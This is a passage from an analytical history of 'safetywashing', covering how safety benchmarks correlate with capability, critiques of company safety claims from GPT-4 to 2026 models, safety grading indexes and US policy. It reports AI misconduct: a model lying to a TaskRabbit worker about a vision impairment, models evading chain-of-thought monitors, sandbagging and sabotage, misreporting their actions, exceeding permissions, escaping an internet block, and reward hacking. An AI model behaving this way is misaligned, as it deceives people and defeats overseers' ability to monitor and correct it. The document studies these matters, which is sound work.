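ImageNet-A also illustrates the paper's claim that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which tests measure something distinct from capability. Researchers class it as a test of "adversarial robustness", along with attacks that alter an image by tiny, calculated amounts. The arguments for studying the two sound alike, but resistance to the calculated attacks had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy. Believing that a test measures something other than capability because it has a different name is an example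 of what psychologists call the "jangle fallacy".

### What a low correlation leaves open

The low correlation between bias tests and capability does not by itself justify counting them as safety research. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

Some of the low correlations with capability may also be mostly noise. If a benchmark is unrelated to capability, scores from 26 independent models will usually still show a correlation between about −39% and 39% by chance, so the results for CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous BBQ questions are compatible with no relationship. The real range is probably wider because the models were not independent, and eight of them came from the Qwen-1.5 family. Both correlations also changed sign between base and chat models. For base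 models, the correlation was −31.6% for CrowS-Pairs and 30.8% for ambiguous BBQ.

The correlation also doesn't show whether a test is relevant to catastrophic risk. HarmBench measures how often a model resists requests for harmful help. When Ren and colleagues broke down its results by subject, the chat models' capability had a correlation of −34.1% with resistance to harassment requests and −22.1% with resistance to biological and chemical requests, both tested against human-written jailbreaks. These figures give no reason to treat the two subjects differently. The subjects differ in how many people could die, and showing that requires an argument about the world outside the test.

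*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found faults that measuring their correlation with capability would not reveal. Of these, 170 cover only risks that their designers defined in advance, such as toxic replies to fixed prompts, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour. For 166 of the 210, the main or only result is a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

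As a correction, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a type of request by how often real users make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so users would encounter failures to refuse them about six times as often. Used alone, this correction would give catastrophic risk almost no weight, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Yu and colleagues therefore also want benchmarks to account for severity, which would dominate the result for a catastrophe.

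### Why capability work passes for safety work

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing. One is that people assume whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research, even when they would see it as an ordinary capability paper if it had different authors and a new introduction. Another is that companies under pressure from the public or regulators can look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. The third is that grants for safety research give researchers a reason to describe their work as safety.

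These are plausible, but the study does not test them. The correlations show that many benchmarks give people an opportunity to safetywash, but not how many people did so or whether they did it knowingly. Association requires no dishonesty, and it would apply equally to a swear-word filter built by a team called "safety".

The proposed remedy rests on **differential safety progress**, meaning improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability has come with two extra points on some safety test. A new model scores 3 points higher on capability and 8 points higher on the safety test. The capability gain alone would have brought 6 of those 8 points, so the differential progress is 2 points.

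Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already argued for judging safety research this way. They accept that a more intelligent system can avoid some accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so greater intelligence has a mixed effect on the total risk. Capability research also has plenty of people and money. They would rather safety researchers worked on problems such as anomaly detection, where they found that some methods do better than a model's general accuracy would predict.

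Ren and colleagues turn this into three recommendations:

- Anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.
- Designers should aim for benchmarks with a low correlation. Someone who cares about honesty, for instance, should measure honesty separately from knowledge.
- Developers should claim improved safety only when they have made differential progress, and should not present benchmarks that track capability as evidence of it.

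They add that developers should repeat the measurements as training methods change. They also recommend moving effort from safety problems that bigger models will solve anyway to those that will persist or get worse.

That last piece of advice depends on the benchmark measuring the right thing. A high correlation might mean that the problem goes away as models improve, or that the test misses the part that remains. More capable models do better on MT-Bench because they follow ordinary instructions better, but the fear about alignment is that a very capable model might follow instructions only while doing so suits its own aims. Ren and colleagues concede that existing alignment benchmarks do not capture such cases, which is a good reason to build better tests rather than leave the problem to capability researchers.

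### Objections from other researchers

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study on the Alignment Forum, alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer methods that don't.

A commenter questioned whether correlation was the right measure, since what matters for safetywashing is how much a benchmark's score rises with capability. A benchmark could rank models in exactly the order of their capability, but if the weakest scored 79 and the strongest 81, no company would boast about the difference. A co-author of the study largely agreed, saying that they had chosen correlation to have one standard figure for every benchmark and could have explained the point about small differences better.

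Another commenter raised the more serious objection that the most capable models tend to be the newest, and their developers have probably had more safety techniques to use on them. A correlation between capability and safety may therefore reflect the industry's recent history and reveal little about the test. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would become positive even if the questions stayed the same. The commenter added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models that had undergone safety work.

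The paper acknowledges that the figures depend on the choice of models, and presents them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will remain as models grow. It says the method makes most sense within a group of models trained in the same way.

The paper also expresses the hope that researchers will find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. Whenever someone succeeds, the relevant benchmark will correlate highly with capability, which the paper treats as a warning. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the benchmark never measured safety or that somebody has solved the problem, and the only way to tell is to look at how the developers trained the models.

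### Results from newer models

The original study tested models from 2024 or earlier, nearly all of them open-weight. GPT-4o appeared only in an appendix, where it scored well above the others on capability. Later studies have used newer models, but none has repeated the full analysis.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they act as agents. Models' safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Scores on a test close to catastrophic risk were therefore still nearly unrelated to general quality in more recent models.

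*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives some support to the objection about confounding. Its creators tested ten frontier models in ten languages and compared each model's general ability in a language with how often attacks on it succeeded there. The correlation was −0.47, so attacks succeeded less often where ability was greater. (Attack success is bad, so the sign runs the opposite way from the one in Ren and colleagues' study.)

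They then removed each model's average and each language's average. If ability itself protected a model, attacks on it should still succeed less often in the languages where it performs unusually well. But the correlation shrank to −0.03. The original correlation came from average differences between models and between languages, and models can differ in safety training as well as ability.

Wang, Han and their co-authors, five independent researchers, audited four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labeled every record unsafe would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.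 Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The choice of score also determined whether R-Judge looked like a capability test. Its F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models, which would have suggested a strong link with capability, but most of that link disappeared when eleven more models were added.

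AgentHarm, another of the four, has the same problem as WMDP. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, perhaps partly because it was one of the less capable ones.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides capability. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. This is better evidence than a low correlation with capability, because two tests of the same kind of behaviour should agree. However, the estimate comes from 19 models, and the true correlation could be as low as 0.17. The researchers ran each model once per benchmark and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

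A safety score may measure a company's filters rather than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because the companies' filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. Such filters can be good safeguards, but the scores don't show how either model would have answered. Including these scores in a correlation between capability and safety would still put two highly capable models at the top for safety.

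### A questionnaire for safety papers

A correlation requires a benchmark, and much safety research doesn't have one. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed another way to expose weak claims, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own paper. It has 15 questions, of which seven require written answers and eight are checkboxes.

The first eight items concern the effect on advanced AI. Researchers explain how their work should reduce existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, and which background conditions it improves, such as the cost of safety features. They also describe a future in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The boxes they tick are mostly for warning signs, such as findings that rest on strong assumptions, or an approach that reduces capability or profit so much that competitors would avoid it.

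Six more questions cover the balance between safety and capability. Authors explain why their work helps safety more than capability, then name a way it might hasten dangerous AI. They tick a box if, in people, general intelligence or education strongly predicts the skill they study. This question is a rough forerunner of the correlation that Ren and colleagues later calculated for models. The last question is for doubts and clarifications.

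Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled actions as moral or immoral. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the games offer few chances to seek power, and so may not bear directly on existential risk, but argue that teaching agents basic human values is "a necessary first step". In answer to the question about loss of life, they describe an AI that controls critical systems and does harm because it doesn't know what people value.

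The later finding about ETHICS counts against this argument. More capable models recognised moral considerations better without special help, so if the danger is ignorance of those considerations, it may shrink as models grow. The case for Jiminy Cricket is stronger if it rests on how agents behave, which the games also measure.

Commenters on Scholl's original post disputed the value of these sheets. One of the people behind the idea wrote that they make researchers explain their thinking and collect evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. A critic compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students complete before an experiment, saying that most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline.

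The critic's example was a published sheet from a paper on using AI for forecasting. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with a turbulent world. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, and had stopped because they believed it didn't matter much for alignment. At that level of abstraction, the critic said, nearly any AI paper could claim to reduce existential risk. The critic therefore expected widespread use of the sheets to pressure researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something, which would produce more safetywashing.

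Someone who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought blog posts, social influence and vague language would be easier to exploit. Without a questionnaire, in this person's view, the forecasting researchers would still tell funders that their paper helped with safety, perhaps in different words for each funder, and the critic would have no text to dispute. This person did not want every conference to require a questionnaire, and would make it a condition only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, because those papers already claim to help with safety.

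That restriction addresses much of the worry about pressure, but not all of it, because safety funding is itself a reason to start making the claim. The forecasting sheet partly supports both positions. It let its authors make a remote connection sound important, but it also gave the critic something definite to attack. Neither the critic nor the defender had evidence about how funders use the sheets. The defender hoped funders would challenge the answers and conceded that no form could help if they only looked at the boxes.

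## Company safety claims, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its main safety claim to customers was about content. On the product page, *GPT-4* (2023), OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", and that it was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Information about whether the model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control was only in the system card, a much longer document.

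AI companies now publish both an advertisement and a system card for most major models, so outsiders can compare the two and see whether a company uses its work on offensive content to appear careful about catastrophic risk.

### What the 82% figure measured

The 82% figure is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered 50 × (1 − 0.82) = 9. The product page gives only the percentage, so a customer could not tell how often GPT-4 still answered such requests. OpenAI's technical report gives more informative numbers for toxic text. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

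A count of forbidden answers also leaves out how much harm each one can do. If GPT-4 gives 18% as many forbidden answers as GPT-3.5, the total harm still rises if its average forbidden answer is more than 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6 times as harmful. That is unlikely for insults, because a more capable model's insults are not much more harmful. It is quite possible for instructions on making a pathogen, because a weaker model's instructions may not work at all.

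"Disallowed content" includes both offensive material and requests that could lead to many deaths. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists requests that an early version answered and the launch version mostly refused, including ones for a letter threatening rape, ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, and instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home. The launch version still complied with a request to disguise an antisemitic message. The 82% figure combines both kinds of content, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from requests that could lead to many deaths.

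### The tests that stayed in the system card

OpenAI examined twelve areas of risk in the card, from made-up facts to weapons. Its testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy. It could rework some biochemical compounds already described online, but the testers did not get it to design new ones, and many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to produce a weapon.

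One tester gave an early version access to scientific literature, a chemical catalogue and other tools. The model used them to find compounds for sale similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI acknowledged that someone could use the same steps to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for power-seeking. It connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then investigated whether the model could make money, set up more copies and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

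ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. But ARC could not fine-tune it and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could judge these dangers reliably.

None of this is on the product page. OpenAI says there that it consulted more than 50 experts, but not what they found, and it lists social biases, hallucinations and adversarial prompts as the model's known limitations. OpenAI's research announcement, *GPT-4*, likewise describes six months of "iteratively aligning" the model and reports the best results so far on factuality, steerability and staying within guardrails.

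The card gives a further reason for those six months. OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between companies and lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters how to reduce that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would both help. Customers who read about the six months of safety work would not have learned of this forecast.

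OpenAI's choice of headline fits the first step in a charge of reputation laundering, since the company publicised its content work and left its evidence on catastrophic risk in the system card. The choice also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI had built automated measurements for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, while ARC's preliminary experiment on power-seeking gave no percentage to advertise. OpenAI also published the TaskRabbit story itself, which a company intent on hiding the danger would not have done.

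There is much less evidence for the other two steps, that the audience was misled and that the company benefited. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the 82% figure but accurately described it as an improvement in handling requests that break OpenAI's content policies. One article doesn't show what other readers concluded, but it does show that a narrow claim can reach the public without being broadened.

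### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had nearly reversed the order. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points. The first is that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The next five points cover resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and behaviour as an agent. The last covers difficult conversations and protections for users under 18.

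The fifth point is that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it puts in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It is also less likely to include anything incriminating there. This is unwelcome because OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading that reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors.

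The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, was more flattering. It introduces the model as the smartest and most aligned in the world, then gives its scores in mathematics, reasoning and hacking. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* complained that the launch highlighted gains while the more consequential details were in the safety disclosures, which one could also have said of GPT-4. But the most alarming classification, the Critical rating, did reach the news. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported it and explained that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing.

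"Most aligned" is a bigger claim than "82% less likely to respond", and it is closer to the concern about losing control. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If both models misbehaved 100 times, but the monitor caught Sol 80 times and Astra only 40, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI found that Astra can evade monitors, so this possibility is worth ruling out, although the finding gives no sign that Astra hid anything during the coding tasks.

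According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found in simulated tests that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra may still behave better than Sol in ordinary office work, where OpenAI did much of its testing, but a customer who read only OpenAI's phrase "most aligned" would not expect it to do worse on tests like these.

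OpenAI (2026) keeps updating the full system card and publishes a list of the changes. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, the company corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. It also noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Publishing corrections is good practice, but most readers had already formed their impression of the model from the announcement.

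### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also keeps the subjects apart. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment as separate assessments. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, starts with evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. There, Anthropic reasons partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, an overall more capable model that it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. If the judgement about Fable 5 was wrong, the one about Opus 5 loses much of its support.

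In September, Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. It is clear from the card's summary that these safeguards have little to do with offensive language.

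Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the subjects separately. One of his posts covers what he calls the "mundane alignment" of Opus 4.6. A second, *Claude Opus 4.6*, covers sabotage, deception, and catastrophic and existential risks, which he thinks matter most. He agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

Zvi Mowshowitz's review of a later model, *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes how a company can mislead by redefining a danger, a method unrelated to offensive content. Anthropic had defined one danger as a model that could significantly help people make novel biological or chemical weapons. The new wording, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires the model to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. This threshold is harder to reach, so a model can become more dangerous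 and still stay below it. Mowshowitz calls the change a weakening, while Anthropic called it a clarification in the system card and a revision in the policy itself.

If he is right, separate chapters for content and catastrophe would not have kept readers from being misled, because the misleading step is in the chapter on catastrophe. Anthropic could reply that expertise is what a would-be attacker lacks most. Mowshowitz accepts that lacking a leading virologist is an obstacle but doubts that it is the only important one.

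### How an overall grade hides a weak one

The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies separately on current harms and existential safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. This edition appeared in July, and the institute listed no newer one in early December.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
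|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first with an overall score of 2.66, a C+. Its grades in the six domains, with their values on the usual American scale in parentheses, were C+ (2.3) for risk assessment, B− (2.7) for current harms, B− (2.7) for safety frameworks, D+ (1.3) for existential safety, B (3.0) for governance and B+ (3.3) for sharing information.

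If Anthropic had scored zero for existential safety, and the six domains counted equally, its average would be (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 0 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 ≈ 2.33, which is still a C+. A company could therefore do nothing to prevent extinction and keep the best overall grade in the industry, as long as it did well at publishing documents and limiting everyday harm. The institute prints the domain grades beside the overall one, but someone who sees only "C+" in a headline can't tell how the company scored on existential safety.

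Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. This is consistent with companies putting their effort where the public will notice it, but existential safety is also harder. Engineers know many ways to make a chatbot less abusive, while nobody has shown how to control a system much more capable than people. A company that tried equally hard at both would probably still get a lower mark for existential safety. "Current harms" also covers more than content, since the reviewers treated the industry's growing military work as an emerging harm of this kind.

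The grades are the judgements of seven reviewers, who could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averages their marks and keeps the individual ones confidential. One of the reviewers is David Krueger, whose criticism of the word "alignment" appears earlier in this history. Companies supplied some of the evidence through a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

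The Future of Life Institute also concluded that the reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how the companies did business or what they supported in legislation. This finding comes closer to reputation laundering than a low grade does, because it concerns what the companies wanted people to believe. But it is about what executives say, and it doesn't single out content filters as their means of reassurance.

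### Which kind of work buys goodwill

In an online discussion of safetywashing, one commenter argued that researchers concerned about extinction need not worry much about the practice. Extinction seems strange to people who don't already take it seriously, the commenter said, so a company can win public goodwill more easily by addressing familiar concerns. The commenter thought that people who work on other kinds of safety, or on sharing the benefits of AI, had more reason to worry.

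If this is right, companies are more likely to use content work for safetywashing, as critics suspect, but the people who do that work are the main victims. A researcher who has spent years reducing racial bias may find that a company's use of her field in advertisements has made the public cynical about it, while research on extinction continues much as before.

Another participant replied that people who worry about extinction have some influence and include talented machine-learning researchers, so companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can gain recruits by appearing to care about extinction. The two arguments are compatible because they are about different audiences. OpenAI's GPT-4 documents are consistent with both, since they included a figure about disallowed content for customers and an experiment on power-seeking for specialists. OpenAI could also simply have been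 telling each audience what it would find useful.

The goodwill argument looks weaker in 2026. Altman and Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have both publicly called for slower AI development, and a company can now get sympathetic coverage by talking about catastrophic risk. Work on offensive content still helps sell chatbots, but companies no longer need to talk about it in place of catastrophic risk, which once seemed too strange to mention.

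In another exchange, a participant defined safetywashing without reference to an audience, as research that the employer's economic and reputational incentives have "substantially skewed". Asked whether the word meant safety research at an AI company by people whose work was useless or harmful there but would not have been elsewhere, the participant said no. The signs of skewed research would be errors that tend to favour the employer, or a body of work that those incentives explain better than a neutral concern about risk does. The process could be subconscious or spread over many people. The participant admitted that it is hard to judge, since people are good at deceiving themselves.

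This definition is wider than Scholl's or Vaintrob's. A researcher could report her results accurately, claim nothing about catastrophe and still be safetywashing if her employer's interests determined which problem she worked on. The definition therefore covers Dai's worry about the commercial appeal of preference training. It also makes the accusation very hard to answer, because nearly everyone who works for a company chooses problems that interest the company. The part about errors is easier to check, because outsiders could collect the corrections that companies make to their system cards and count how many of the original mistakes had made a model look safer than it was.

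The participants also disagreed about who was to blame. One half-jokingly suggested the word "safetywishing" for cases where nobody meant to mislead. Another compared the researchers to people who provide a fig leaf of safety research for a tobacco company, and thought them responsible even if they had convinced themselves that their work was fine. The person who had asked about the definition blamed supervisors, arguing that a junior researcher who needs a job is unlikely to stand up to an experienced mentor.

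### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

If a company's incentives had completely distorted its research, the company would rarely find a reason to hold back a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped the planned October launch of a new model after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

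The model was also less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint. An agent is more useful if it keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but the obstacle may be a limit that somebody set on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

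These faults don't involve offensive content, but they resemble the early stages of a catastrophe, though not a catastrophe itself. People can't stay in control of a system that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The decision is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than any figure for disallowed content.

It is less clear how much growth, speed and profit OpenAI gave up, which was the Turkish columnist's test. OpenAI gave up a launch, and the news came just before its annual developer conference. But it kept the underlying model, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would investigate the regression and continue to refine the model. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. If that model replaced the shelved one, customers waited at most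 seven weeks beyond the planned date.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Few businesses would pay for an agent that acts without permission and misreports what it did, so the shelving does not show what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted. The decision about the original GPT-6 Astra is a better test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, said that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards before release. The company then released Astra with limits on its most powerful hacking abilities and monitoring of all its tool use, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. OpenAI made sacrifices for safety both times, but it accepted a longer delay for the model that was worse at following instructions.

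OpenAI continued to promote autonomous agents after the shelving. The next day it added an appendix to the Astra system card about a product called dots, which it described as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". Such advertising language is out of place in a safety report.

A separate pause that month may have been more expensive. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so OpenAI may well have been protecting itself from another scandal, but it did stop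 the models, whatever its motive.

Stuart Russell, another of the index's reviewers, had complained in July that companies were planning to release new systems even when this was "demonstrably unsafe". OpenAI's decision is one counterexample, but his complaint was about commitments, and the decision did not commit OpenAI to anything about its next model.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. In December, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker of independent model tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of attempts in a 25-scenario test of reward hacking, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 4.1% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%. Reward hacking is related to the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is a different fault. Mowshowitz,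 in *AI #197*, found the new model intelligent but in many ways less useful. Stricter training in staying within limits could have that effect, but that is a guess.

The same tracker covers ideological bias and cheating, and it reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Most other public data on safety still come from the developers. OpenAI has since agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

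## Governments: from the 2023 executive order to the renamed safety institutes

In 2023 the American and British governments both treated bias and catastrophic risk as part of safe AI, and in 2025 both separated them. Their decisions test a prediction that Christiano had made about inoffensive chatbots, that a shared label would turn people against both kinds of work. Critics of "woke AI" attacked AI safety by name, and the United States dropped a compulsory measure against catastrophic risk. But some opponents of that measure objected to the burden on companies, and they might have defeated it anyway.

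### What Biden's order covered

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not support the claim by one participant in the online discussion of corporate censorship that the order was largely about discrimination and bias.

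Biden's 2023 executive order sets out eight principles. Safety and security come first, and equity and civil rights come fourth, after competition and workers' interests. The section on safety and security takes up nine of the order's 36 pages, and the section on civil rights takes up four. Discrimination also comes up in passages on consumers, hospitals and schools, so four pages is an undercount, but discrimination is still not the order's main subject.

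The two sections also differ in force. In the safety section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

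- making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- escaping human control through deception.

Until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

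The order required developers to tell the government how they protected the model from theft and what they had found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It asked for results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, developers had to report only the tests they had already chosen to run. The order did not stop a developer with alarming results from releasing its model.

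The civil rights section puts no comparable duty on AI developers. Biden told the attorney general to call a meeting of civil rights officials and to report on AI in sentencing and policing. He told the Department of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring, and he "encouraged" financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias. These measures concern jobs, housing and prison sentences, and have little to do with offensive chatbot output.

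The order mixes the two subjects in places. Its definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in the same sentence as unforeseen behaviour and misuse. The safety section also includes measures against AI-generated images of child abuse and fake intimate pictures of real people, directly after those on biological weapons. In the health care section, Biden ordered an "AI safety program" to track clinical errors, including those that harm patients through bias. A critic could therefore fairly say that "AI safety" in the order included discrimination, but not that it mostly meant discrimination.

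### The Gemini images and the fear of "woke AI"

Less than four months later, in February 2024, a content problem with Google's Gemini chatbot became national news. Users who asked for pictures of historical figures received Black founding fathers and Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. It said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The generator had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

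Google had been trying to fix a real content harm, the tendency of image generators to draw doctors as men. The correction made Gemini less accurate, and many conservatives took its pictures as proof that Google was imposing its politics.

In March the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of executives and academics who advise the White House, held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, that one unnamed attendee was worried about the wider definition. The attendee thought it mixed inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and that "AI safety" might then come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". The committee did not adopt this opinion.

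Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the particular danger they meant, such as deepfakes. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of content moderation, called the confusion over terms purposeful and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

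Yudkowsky also suspected that people who work on bias were broadening every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to stop those efforts. He gave Albergotti no evidence for this, and the suspicion fits badly with Krueger's account, in which people worried about extinction broadened "AI safety" themselves to make it respectable.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", took the opposite view. She said that academics and corporate trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had narrowed it in 2023. The American version covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. She said all of these had some support in both parties.

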